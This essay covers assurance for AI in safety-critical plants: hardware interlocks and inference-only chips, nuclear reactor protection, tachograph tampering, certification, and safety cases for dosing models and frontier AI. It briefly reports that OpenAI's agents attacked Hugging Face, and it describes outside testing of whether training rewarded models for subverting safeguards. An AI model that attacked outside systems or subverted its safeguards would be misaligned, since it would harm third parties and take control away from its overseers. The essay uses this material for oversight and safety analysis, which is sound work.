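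Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but accept that early versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI companies would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong political support. The design should stay within these limits. They wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027. They roughly estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the hardware into all the leading accelerators, and that older accelerators without it would stay useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the estimate was published, the protected accelerators would not have displaced the older ones before the end of 2028. Devices added to existing accelerators could be deployed sooner but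 would probably be easier to defeat.

A year later, Ansari rated chip-level metering of AI computation, including flexHEG, as still needing research and development. Nobody has published how much the interlock would slow an accelerator.

A barrier at a waterworks could use the same layout much sooner, because the hardest engineering problems in flexHEG come from the speed and heat of the accelerator. The barrier would need a small, open processor in a sealed case between the AI and the pump, but it would handle only a few commands a minute and give off little heat.

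### Chips that can't train new models

FlexHEG adds a rule-checker to a chip that can train models. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but aren't practical for training new ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan to Nautilus. The chips could also block any model that hadn't passed safety standards. The resulting "hardwired pause" might last ten years.

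The plan relies on the scale of training and a concentrated chip supply chain. Fithian says training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months, which would be hard to disguise as other work. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the pause would need the United States and China to agree. Three of the researchers also concede in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that it might not last without a thorough count of existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that owners could probably convert some current inference chips to training without much effort, and estimates that suitable chips are one to four years away.

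The proposal would slow the arrival of more capable models, but it wouldn't make the AI already in a hospital or waterworks any safer. A small dosing model can be trained on an ordinary computer. One version of the idea could still help a regulator. Some chips have a single model's parameters built into their circuits, so an inspector could check the model's version by checking the chip. Replacing the model, even to correct an error, would require a new chip. Taalas, which makes such chips, claims it can start shipping new ones about two months after receiving a model.

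### Nuclear weapons and lorries

Governments have relied on protected devices for decades. In late 1960, members of the US Congress visited NATO bases and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft with very little to stop the allies from using them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for such weapons in National Security Action Memorandum 160. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code, and later versions lock up after too many wrong attempts.

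There is no public record of anyone detonating an American nuclear weapon without authority. This is encouraging, but guards and two-person rules also protect these weapons, and governments keep most of the technical record secret. The people who had to use the weapons also resisted the locks. The US Navy kept them off its submarine missiles for decades because it feared that a submarine cut off from its commanders couldn't retaliate. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had set a related lock on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied this in 2014. A plant manager worried about interrupting the water supply has a similar reason to want an easy way around a barrier.

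The digital tachograph is a closer parallel to a commercial plant, because the company that owns the device may profit from defeating it. Since May 2006, most new lorries in the EU have had to carry one. It records driving time, speed and distance so that inspectors can enforce limits such as nine hours' driving on a normal day. A sensor on the gearbox sends signed data to a recording unit in the cab, and each driver has a personal smart card. The resulting record should be hard to falsify, but the device doesn't stop a tired driver from driving.

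Some operators falsified tachograph records anyway. In January 2009, the European Commission's Recommendation 2009/60/EC advised roadside inspectors and workshops on finding devices that manipulate tachographs. Later that year, the Commission required newer units to compare the gearbox sensor's readings with an independent source of motion data. Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 then added satellite positioning and a radio link that helps inspectors choose which lorries to stop. It also requires audits of the workshops that install and calibrate tachographs, and measures against conflicts of interest between workshops and transport companies.

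These changes show where officials thought the system was vulnerable. Signatures protect a reading after the sensor has produced it, but they don't ensure that the reading is accurate. The cloudiness meter at a waterworks has the same weakness. Inspections catch some manipulation, but the cases they catch don't show how many drivers go undetected.

### Who certifies the hardware

A tachograph can't go on sale until it has a security certificate under the Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating security products. A laboratory examines the device against a written list of threats and requirements, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. The seven standard assurance levels describe how thorough the examination was, and a high level doesn't mean that nobody can defeat the device.

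FIPS 140-3 is the corresponding American standard for cryptographic devices. Independent laboratories test each device, and a programme run by the US and Canadian governments issues the certificate. The standard has four levels. At Level 2, a device must show evidence of tampering, and at Level 4 it must detect attempts to penetrate its enclosure from any direction and respond by erasing its keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the top rating under the FIPS 140 programme.

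An operator who relies on attestation therefore also relies on a laboratory, a certification body and a chip manufacturer. Certification suits this hardware better than it suits a learned component, because the device is small, its requirements are precise, and one examination can serve thousands of plants. Assessors can still miss flaws. In 2017, researchers led by Masaryk University in Czechia found that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had been generating weak keys, although the faulty software had passed evaluations under both the Common Criteria and an earlier version of the FIPS standard. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards until their holders updated them.

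A flaw like that in the chips that guard waterworks would be a common-cause failure. Every plant with the same chip could lose its protection on the same day, so a regulator would need a second barrier that works without the chip, such as a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose.

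## How nuclear power assures safety

Nuclear regulators have long wanted a second barrier of a different kind, in case a hidden flaw disables the first. A reactor's protection system is technical enforcement because it shuts the reactor down when a measurement passes a limit, regardless of commands from the operators or the control computers. It also needs certification, because the company running the plant can't load fuel until a regulator has accepted the evidence that the protection system will work.

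### Defence in depth

Designers of nuclear plants assume that any precaution can fail, so they put another behind it. They call this defence in depth. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides it into five levels:

| Level | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Cautious design, good materials, regular maintenance |
| 2 | Detect and correct departures from normal operation | The control system lowers the power when a pump slows down |
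| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Automatic shutdown and emergency cooling |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident | A strong building that holds in radioactive material if fuel melts |
| 5 | Protect the public after a release | Evacuation and iodine tablets |

An AI that adjusted a reactor's power would belong at Level 2, like any other control system, and Level 3 would have to handle the AI's mistakes.

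### From a sensor reading to the control rods

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, outlines how the protection system detects a fault and shuts the reactor down. Engineers call such a shutdown a trip. In a plant with four channels, it works like this:

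1. Four sets of sensors measure the same quantity, such as the coolant temperature or the flow of neutrons that keeps the chain reaction going.
2. Each channel compares its own reading with a threshold and votes for a trip if the reading is beyond it.
3. Voting logic counts the votes. Two out of four are enough.
4. Circuit breakers cut the current to the electromagnets that hold the control rods above the core.
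5. The rods fall into the core within a few seconds, absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction.

Each comparison is simple, but there are many. The inputs to the protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor, include the neutron flow, measured over three ranges, and a calculation of how close the water is to forming a film of steam that would insulate the fuel (Wilson, *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*).

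The rods also fall if the power supply to the magnets fails, so the most likely electrical fault moves the reactor towards a safe state. But the fuel still gives off about 6% of its full-power heat just after a trip, so the protection system must also start pumps and open valves.

Automatic protections do not help if operators have switched them off. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators had disabled several before the explosion, and the control rods were so badly designed that inserting them briefly increased the power.

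Regulators expect a protection system to meet the single-failure criterion, which means that it must still do its job if any one of its components fails. Voting by two out of four meets this. One dead channel can't prevent a trip, and one false reading can't cause one. Designers use three methods to stop failures from spreading or coinciding:

- **Redundancy** means installing more copies than the task needs, such as four channels where two would do.
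- **Separation** means keeping the copies apart, with walls, distance and independent power supplies, so that one fire can't destroy them all.
- **Diversity** means doing the same job in different ways. Control rods can stop the chain reaction, and so can boron, a neutron absorber, dissolved in the coolant.

Fukushima Daiichi had plenty of redundancy in March 2011, with 13 emergency diesel generators. But the tsunami flooded most of them or the electrical equipment they fed, and three reactors melted down. The one generator that kept supplying power was on higher ground and was cooled by air instead of seawater. It helped save the plant's other two fuelled reactors.

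### Identical software in every channel

Four channels that run the same program can formally meet the single-failure criterion and still fail together. A worn relay in one channel does not affect the others, but a programming error is present in all four. Because the channels receive nearly the same readings, the conditions that trigger the error in one will probably trigger it in the rest.

*An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) estimates the size of this problem for a four-channel trip system. It puts the chance that the software of one processor fails by itself at about 1.55 in 10,000, and the chance of a common-cause failure in all four channels at about 8.5 in a million. Suppose that each channel had one processor and that all failures were independent. At least three would have to fail to prevent a trip, with a probability of about

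4 × (1.55 × 10⁻⁴)³ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹

The common-cause failure is more than 500,000 times as likely, so a fifth identical channel would add almost no safety. The estimates are rough, because the method is meant for software with very little test data, but even a large error in them wouldn't change this conclusion.

Welbourne, who used to work for the British nuclear engineering firm NNC, explains why one system can't be enough. Some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year. Many regulators want all releases of radioactive material together to occur less than about once in a million years. The protection against such a fault may therefore fail no more than

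10⁻⁶ ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁷

times per demand, or once in 10 million. Human errors in requirements, design, manufacture and maintenance limit what anyone can credibly claim for a single system to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, however many copies it contains. So the plant needs two systems, different enough that their failure probabilities can be multiplied.

Experts disagree about how different two safety systems must be to count as independent. France used computers for both the main protection system of its 1,300-megawatt reactors and the system that supports it, and claimed that the two were independent because they used the technology in very different ways. Canada's Darlington plant has two computer-based shutdown systems with different machines and programming languages. A British study group was more sceptical, warning in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood,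 Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) that extreme reliability claims based on complete independence between two programs "are not believable". A 1986 experiment had already given evidence for this. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written from one specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes at the same difficult points, much as neural networks trained on similar images can fail on the same inputs.

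### Sizewell B

Britain had to decide how far to trust protection software when Nuclear Electric built Sizewell B, which first supplied electricity in 1995. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the designers intended the reactor's computer-based primary protection system to protect against all faults, and its secondary system, which has no computers, to protect against "the less unlikely faults".

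This division saves money without weakening protection much. Suppose the primary system fails once in 1,000 demands. If a fault is expected once in 10,000 years, the primary system alone reduces the accident frequency to once in 10 million years. But a fault that happens every year would still cause an accident every 1,000 years, so the plant needs the second system as well.

By the usual account, the original target for Sizewell B's primary protection system was one failure in 10,000 demands, but the regulator finally accepted a claim of one in 1,000. Inspectors could accept the weaker figure only if the rest of the plant's protection made up the difference. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) found that common-cause failures, not random hardware failures, limited the reliability that Nuclear Electric could claim for either the primary or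 the secondary system.

Even the weaker figure took a great deal of work to support. Welbourne reports 250 person-years of effort for about 100,000 lines of code, which comes to roughly two lines per person per working day. The reviewers:

- read the documents and the code, and traced each requirement through to the program;
- analysed the code mathematically without running it, using a tool called MALPAS;
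- compared the program in the computer's memory with the code that the programmers had written, in case the translation had introduced an error;
- ran the system on simulated faults, with random variations in how the readings changed.

The regulator had learned from Darlington, where Canadian officials demanded much of this evidence only when the system was nearly finished. The Canadians ran about 10,000 random trips without a failure, but a system that fails on average once in 10,000 demands would have a 37% chance of passing such a test. Testing alone couldn't establish the figure claimed for Darlington, which is one reason the reviewers also examined the code.

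Three years after Sizewell B started up, Littlewood and colleagues concluded that computers could make nuclear plants safer, but that the reliability anyone could demonstrate for software was "quite modest" and a plant's design shouldn't depend on more. They treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure as the lowest that could be claimed for protection software. British inspectors still use that limit, and for complex technology they start from about 1 in 10 unless the operator can justify a lower figure.

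### American criteria and the British site licence

The United States and Britain both employ expert regulators and require strong evidence, but they give the operator different tasks. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks an application against written criteria, so the applicant knows in advance what it has to satisfy. For example, federal regulations require that a protection system tolerate a single failure and stay separate from the control system, and further standards cover the protection system's computers. Once plants are running, their operators also review one another's performance through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

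Britain issues a licence for each site and attaches conditions to it. The operator decides how to make the plant safe, then has to persuade the regulator in a safety case. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the operator must show that the risk is below specified limits and that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the safety benefit is worth. The licence conditions let the regulator stop a project at chosen stages. For Sizewell B, a minister gave an assurance that inspectors would not permit fuel loading until they had approved the safety case for the complete protection system (Hansard, 1990).

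British inspectors want two sets of evidence for software. The first, excellence of production, requires the developer to show that competent people followed good practice at every stage, from the requirements to the final tests. The second, independent confidence-building, requires people outside the development team to examine the finished product. Inspectors ask for both because good practice can't guarantee a good program, and a program developed through a poor process may still test well. The FAA and EASA are now arguing about how to balance the same two kinds of evidence for machine learning in aircraft.

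Inspectors still use these requirements. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assessed a Chinese reactor design, the UK HPR1000, and reported that the designers had found significant shortfalls in how the main protection platform was developed and had planned work to address them. At Hinkley Point C, now under construction, the protection software must be independently examined before fuel is loaded. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reports that the engineering firm Atkins expected this to be the largest formal proof yet made with MALPAS.

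The British approach adapts more easily to new technology because the regulator doesn't need a rule for every kind of software. But it makes costs hard to predict, which is why Welbourne advised caution about choosing computers for protection. The written American criteria are more predictable, as long as their writers anticipated the technology.

### Adding up the accidents

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to find out whether these protections together make the plant safe. They list the events that could start an accident, then draw an event tree for each, with a branch wherever a protection could work or fail. They estimate the probability of each branch with a fault tree, which traces a failure back to parts, people and software.

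Here is a small event tree for a reactor that loses the main water supply to its boilers once in ten years. If the trip works, an auxiliary supply should take over. If that supply also fails, the operators can pump cold water into the reactor and let hot water out through a valve. The figures for the two cooling systems are midpoints of ranges in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021). The figure for the trip, 1 failure in 100,000 demands, is the limit Finland set for its reactors, as reported by its regulator, STUK. The frequency of the initial fault is invented.

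| Trip | Auxiliary supply | Last-resort cooling | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Not needed | Safe | About 1 in 10 |
| Works | Fails (1.2 in 1,000) | Works | Safe | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Works | Fails (1.2 in 1,000) | Fails (1.2 in 100) | Core damage | 1.4 in a million |
| Fails (1 in 100,000) | – | – | Assumed core damage | 1 in a million |

The total frequency of core damage is 2.4 in a million per year, or about once in 400,000 years. Most of the risk in the third sequence comes from the operators, who are more likely than the pumps to fail during last-resort cooling. If the trip failed ten times as often, the total would rise nearly fivefold, to about 11 in a million per year. Analysts can use this kind of calculation to work out how reliable the software needs to be before they know its actual reliability.

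If one program both trips the reactor and starts the auxiliary pumps, an error in it could make both functions fail at once, so the analyst can't simply multiply their failure probabilities. The data are also weakest for software. ONR research found that analysts lacked guidance on how to estimate software reliability, so a cautious guess about the software could dominate a calculation that otherwise used realistic figures. An AI component's reliability would be even harder to estimate, because an accident may look nothing like the component's training data.

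### What nuclear regulators say about AI

In June 2023, the NRC began reviewing whether its rules could accommodate AI. Southwest Research Institute wrote the resulting gap assessment, published in October 2024. According to the NRC, the assessment examined the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found the framework generally sufficient. The agency's data scientist Matt Dennis was a little more guarded, telling Nextgov that the regulations were "fairly flexible enough" (*Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025).

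A flexible rule may still leave an applicant unsure what evidence to supply. The assessment recognised some of the difficulties. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report in *GURU* that it names changes in data, opaque reasoning, rare inputs and the lack of a reliable way to tell whether an answer is correct, and that it expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles. Their company, MSBAI, is developing a system in which physics-based models determine the final result, so this reading favours their product, but it is consistent with how nuclear regulators have treated software since the 1980s.

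In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). The principles recommend that developers manage a system according to the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy, and consider the people who work with it. The regulators state that the document represents neither requirements nor guidance, so an operator can't comply with it or breach it.

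Work since then has mostly consisted of meetings, plans and proposals. The IAEA held an international symposium on AI and nuclear energy in Vienna in December 2025. The NRC held a public workshop on the gaps in September 2025, where Dennis (2025) presented recommendations for developing guidance (*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). The agency published an AI strategic plan five days later. By September 2026 it was already preparing to replace its AI strategy, but the officials quoted in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* talked mainly about saving their own staff time. The proposal most directly relevant to plant control is a 2026 rule for microreactors, Part 57, which Grosvenor and colleagues say anticipates autonomous operation. However, autonomous operation doesn't have to involve a learned component.

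Plants are adopting AI faster than regulators are writing guidance for it. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all of the 94 American reactors had been offered AI that year and that most had accepted. One example is NIVA, a virtual assistant that the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August. Such assistants help staff with their work but don't trip reactors or start pumps.

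An assistant can still affect safety if people act on what it says. Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 1998 that operators should have a way to check a computer's advice before acting on it, because wrong advice could lead them to defeat a protection that was working correctly.

*Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a more ambitious plan in July 2026, for a five-layer AI system that would cover everything from a nuclear plant's design to its decommissioning. No evidence has emerged that a learned component has final control over safety at any commercial reactor.

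### What a waterworks or a hospital could borrow

The most useful nuclear practice for AI may be an analysis that Littlewood and colleagues describe. Engineers assume that the ordinary control system sends the worst possible outputs, then show that a separate protection system can handle them, so nobody has to predict what the controller will do. Because the two systems are separate, the operator can also use a less thoroughly examined controller and put most of the effort into the protection system.

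A waterworks could apply this to its dosing controller. Suppose the AI requests a harmful dose ten times a year. A limiter that fails once in 1,000 demands would reduce the overdoses to one a century. A second cut-off that fails once in 100 demands would reduce them to one in 10,000 years without any improvement in the AI, provided the cut-off had its own sensor and shared no software with the limiter.

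How much independent checking a part gets can also depend on how much the plant relies on it. A barrier that has to work 999 times in 1,000 needs outside examination, while a program that only suggests a cheaper dose needs much less scrutiny. The simplest part may deserve the highest safety class. In a recent reactor design, ONR found that a hard-wired protection system had a higher safety class than the computer-based one, and thought this had strong potential to make the two systems independent.

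A reactor is unusually easy to protect in some ways. Engineers know the physics well enough to calculate which temperatures will damage the fuel, and they set the trip thresholds with a margin below those temperatures. A reactor also has a clear safe state, and other power stations can usually replace its electricity when it shuts down, whereas a town that shuts down its water plant eventually runs out of stored water.

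The number of sites matters too. The United States has 94 reactors but roughly 50,000 community water systems, many of them tiny, and none could afford 250 person-years of software review. They would have to split the cost of examining a standard barrier, and any flaw the examiners missed would then be present in every system that used it.

For a hospital that uses AI to prioritize chest scans, the nearest equivalent to a reactor's temperature trip would be a rule that a radiologist must read every scan within two hours, wherever the AI has placed it in the list. A simple timer could set off an alarm without analyzing the scan, but the hospital would still need a radiologist free to respond.

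## Safety cases: requiring the operator to argue that the system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. A certificate for the hospital's scan-sorting tool doesn't cover the night rota, and a technical barrier can't make up for a missing radiologist. Advocates of safety cases would require the hospital to explain, before switching the tool on, why a late scan won't lead to a death in that department with those staff.

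Whoever creates the risk must argue that the system is safe, because that party usually knows the system and the site best. The author of a checklist would have to foresee every hazard at every site. Checklists also divide the work among separate teams, whereas Kapusta and colleagues want a single argument that draws on every team's results. For an AI system at a waterworks, the vendor could write the part of the argument about the model, but only the operator can cover the river, the meters and the people.

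*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. British inspectors still use them to license reactors. Offshore oil operators had to adopt them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The EU AI Act, by contrast, lists what a provider must document but doesn't require an overall argument that the system is safe.

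### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation or test result. The argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. Engineers usually draw these as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

A defeater is a reason the safety argument might fail. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak or too loosely connected to the claim to support it, though the claim may still be true.

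Suppose an AI recommends the dose of coagulant at a water plant, and an operator accepts or rejects each recommendation. The main claim is that the AI won't cause the plant to send out unsafe water while the river stays within its recorded range. A short safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends an adequate dose | Replay of ten years of plant records | The records include only one major flood |
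| An operator will reject a dangerous recommendation in time | Operators rejected a third of recommendations last year | Those may not have been the dangerous ones |
| If the water turns cloudy, a meter will close the outlet | Monthly tests of the meter and valve | The same technician calibrates this meter and the AI's |
| The AI can't make the water unsafe in any other way | A hazard analysis | Too much aluminium-based coagulant can leave dissolved aluminium, which a cloudiness meter doesn't detect |

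The safety case is weakest where it relies on the operator. The outlet valve doesn't respond to dissolved aluminium, so the operator is the only remaining protection against an overdose. The evidence about the operator is poor because a plant could record the same rejection rate whether its operators were catching dangerous recommendations or just disliked large changes.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a way to test evidence like this. They ask how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true, and how likely it would be if *c* were false. One measure of the difference is

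[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] ÷ [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

It is close to 1 for strong evidence, near zero for evidence that doesn't distinguish between the two cases, and negative for evidence against the claim. The rejection rate would score near zero.

A better test would be to slip 30 dangerous recommendations into ordinary shifts, with the pump disconnected from the AI. Suppose the operators catch all 30, and the claim is that they miss one in 100. The chance of that result is about 74% if the claim is true, but only 0.1% if they miss one in five, so the score is above 0.99. If the alternative is instead that they miss one in 20, the chance under that alternative is 21% and the score falls to 0.55. The plant would then need more trials. Bloomfield and Rushby don't generally recommend calculating these numbers in practice, and think rating each likelihood as low, medium or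 high already helps.

They also want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the main claim must be true if the smaller claims are. The table therefore needs its last row. Without it, the operator could fully support the other three claims and still poison the town with aluminium. If no one can support such a claim early in a project, the developer can leave it in the tree as a visible gap.

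According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case isn't complete until the team has dealt with every defeater. They may refute a defeater with further evidence. If they can't, they have to change the system or the argument, or knowingly accept the defeater as a residual doubt. For the aluminium problem, the plant could install a limiter on the pump so that the argument depends much less on the operator.

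### AMLAS: the York method for learned components

The first row of the table is the hardest for a learned component, and a group at the University of York developed a method for it called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work into six stages and 17 activities. Applied to the dosing model, they would go roughly as follows:

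1. **Scoping.** The developer starts with the safety requirements for the whole plant and works out which of them depend on the model. This stage also fixes the setting in which the model will work.
2. **Safety requirements.** The developer turns these into requirements that someone can measure, such as "recommend a dose within 10% of the laboratory result for water up to this cloudiness". Someone then has to check that a model which met them would actually be safe enough.
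3. **Data management.** The developer specifies what the data must contain, collects them and checks them against the specification. They go into separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Model learning.** The developer trains the model on the development data, tests it on the internal test data and revises it.
5. **Verification.** The finished model faces tests or mathematical proofs against the requirements from stage 2. The test data at this stage must have had no influence on the training.
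6. **Deployment.** Engineers connect the model to the plant and test the two together, for instance by cutting off a meter while the model is running.

Much of AMLAS resembles EASA's learning assurance for aircraft, but AMLAS also requires an argument at the end of every stage. The developer fills in a template explaining why that stage's work supports the safety claim, and the completed templates together form a safety case for the component. A reviewer can then check that the records exist and also challenge the developer's reason for using, for example, ten years of them.

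*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through all six stages of AMLAS for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. It shows that a team can complete the method, but the system ran in a simulator under a narrow set of conditions. AMLAS also can't establish how much data is enough, so the developer still has to argue for a figure and someone has to accept it. Because AMLAS covers only the learned component, the wider safety case for the plant has to address the operator, the weakest point in the dosing example.

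### Safety cases for frontier AI

A dosing model does one task at one plant, but frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models) can have millions of users and no fixed task. Their developers therefore have to decide what a safety case should cover.

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it would behave well even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that developers' safety policies already imply an argument from inability, which relies on tests for dangerous capabilities. This is the easiest argument to make, but it fails as soon as a model acquires such a capability. The developer then has to show that its safeguards work or that the model won't use the capability, and the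 paper acknowledges that methods for showing either are at an early stage.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made safety cases a research topic in the same year. Its researchers published sketches and templates, including one for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to add to the risk of cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the York tradition, point out that in this one, the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why passing the tests establishes it.

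Their broader objection is that this work focuses on the decision to release a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not because test flights didn't crash. A safety case for a frontier model should therefore start before training and continue until the developer retires the model. This seems right, because a developer who finds a dangerous tendency only at the end has few good options left.

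They are less persuasive on how much risk to accept. They observe that if a model might cause human extinction, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite, and they look to the test of grossly disproportionate cost that British nuclear operators already have to meet. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is out of proportion to even a tiny reduction in its probability, so someone still has to choose a tolerable probability, as aviation regulators did.

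OpenAI took up the idea in 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, called for "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. At least at first, this would be weaker than a full safety case. OpenAI considered full safety cases the ideal, but acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

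The guidelines address part of the York objection because they apply during training, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they don't cover a model's use inside the company or its release. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about arguments that enumerate risks, which have the same weakness as the last row of the dosing table. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

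### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, an aircraft that had been flying for more than 30 years. BAE Systems completed a safety case for the fleet in 2005. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct.

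Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published the Nimrod Review in October 2009. He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open. The Ministry of Defence team then classified the fire risk from the duct as tolerable. The contractor QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice, supported the sign-off without checking the work properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident.

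In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that the safety case format itself encourages confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as a good hazard analysis does.

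Feakins and colleagues report a similar complaint from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. That is good practice, but the Nimrod team was also supposed to follow good practice.

### Can challenge fix the problem?

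Advocates of safety cases generally accept that confirmation bias is a danger, and have tried to make arguing against the case part of the method. Bloomfield and Rushby make the search for defeaters a documented part of the case. They also suggest writing a countercase, a full argument that the main claim is false, which is close to what Leveson wants. At the water plant, someone would have to argue as strongly as possible that the AI will poison the town.

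Clymer and colleagues made a related proposal for frontier AI, in which a regulator would read the safety case alongside a "risk case" arguing that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases. This objection seems to confuse two ideas. Haddon-Cave used "risk case" as a new name for a shorter and plainer safety case, so the ministry's rejection of his version is no reason to reject the proposal by Clymer and colleagues.

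OpenAI's guidelines include a version of this opposition. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another member of the team must write a dissent looking for flaws in the safety argument, and that the training team must respond to it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. But the dissenter is a colleague and may not want to be the person who stops a major project.

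Outside assessors have less to lose than the operator from an unfavourable finding. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on November 16. One, Apollo Research, is to spend four months testing specific claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting safeguards and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Claims this specific suit a safety case because an outsider can look for a counterexample. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

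The search for defeaters can become paperwork too. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that a search without a systematic process depends on the reviewers' expertise and can suffer from the same confirmation bias. A team can also list weak objections and refute them, which makes the case look stronger than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls these "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reasons for dismissing each one, so that a reviewer can check them. *CoDefeater* (2024) uses two case studies to examine whether language models can help people find defeaters. Such a tool might notice the aluminium, but it could also produce a long list of trivial doubts for a tired reviewer to dismiss.

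Evidence that safety cases make systems safer is thin. Leveson complained in 2011 that their supporters offered little beyond personal experience. In 2016, Mark Sujan and colleagues reviewed practice in six British industries and suggested that hospitals use safety cases to set out their risks rather than to prove to a regulator that they are safe. A 2017 report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill drew on more than 50 publications and interviews with about a dozen practitioners, so much of its evidence concerns what people believe they gain from safety cases.

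Accident records can't easily settle the question either. After Piper Alpha, Britain introduced offshore safety cases at about the same time as it moved responsibility for platform safety to a new regulator, so any later improvement could have come from either change. A better test would be to give several teams the same system with known faults hidden in it, ask some to write a safety case and others to use a checklist, and count the faults each team finds.

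## Certifying the barrier instead of the AI

A safety case for a learned component needs an argument about the training data, and that argument is often the hardest part of the case to support. Advocates of certifying the barrier would mostly avoid it. Like designers of reactor protection systems, they would assume that the controller will sometimes issue a dangerous command. They would therefore apply the strict standards to a simple device that can overrule the controller, such as a limiter on a waterworks' dosing pump.

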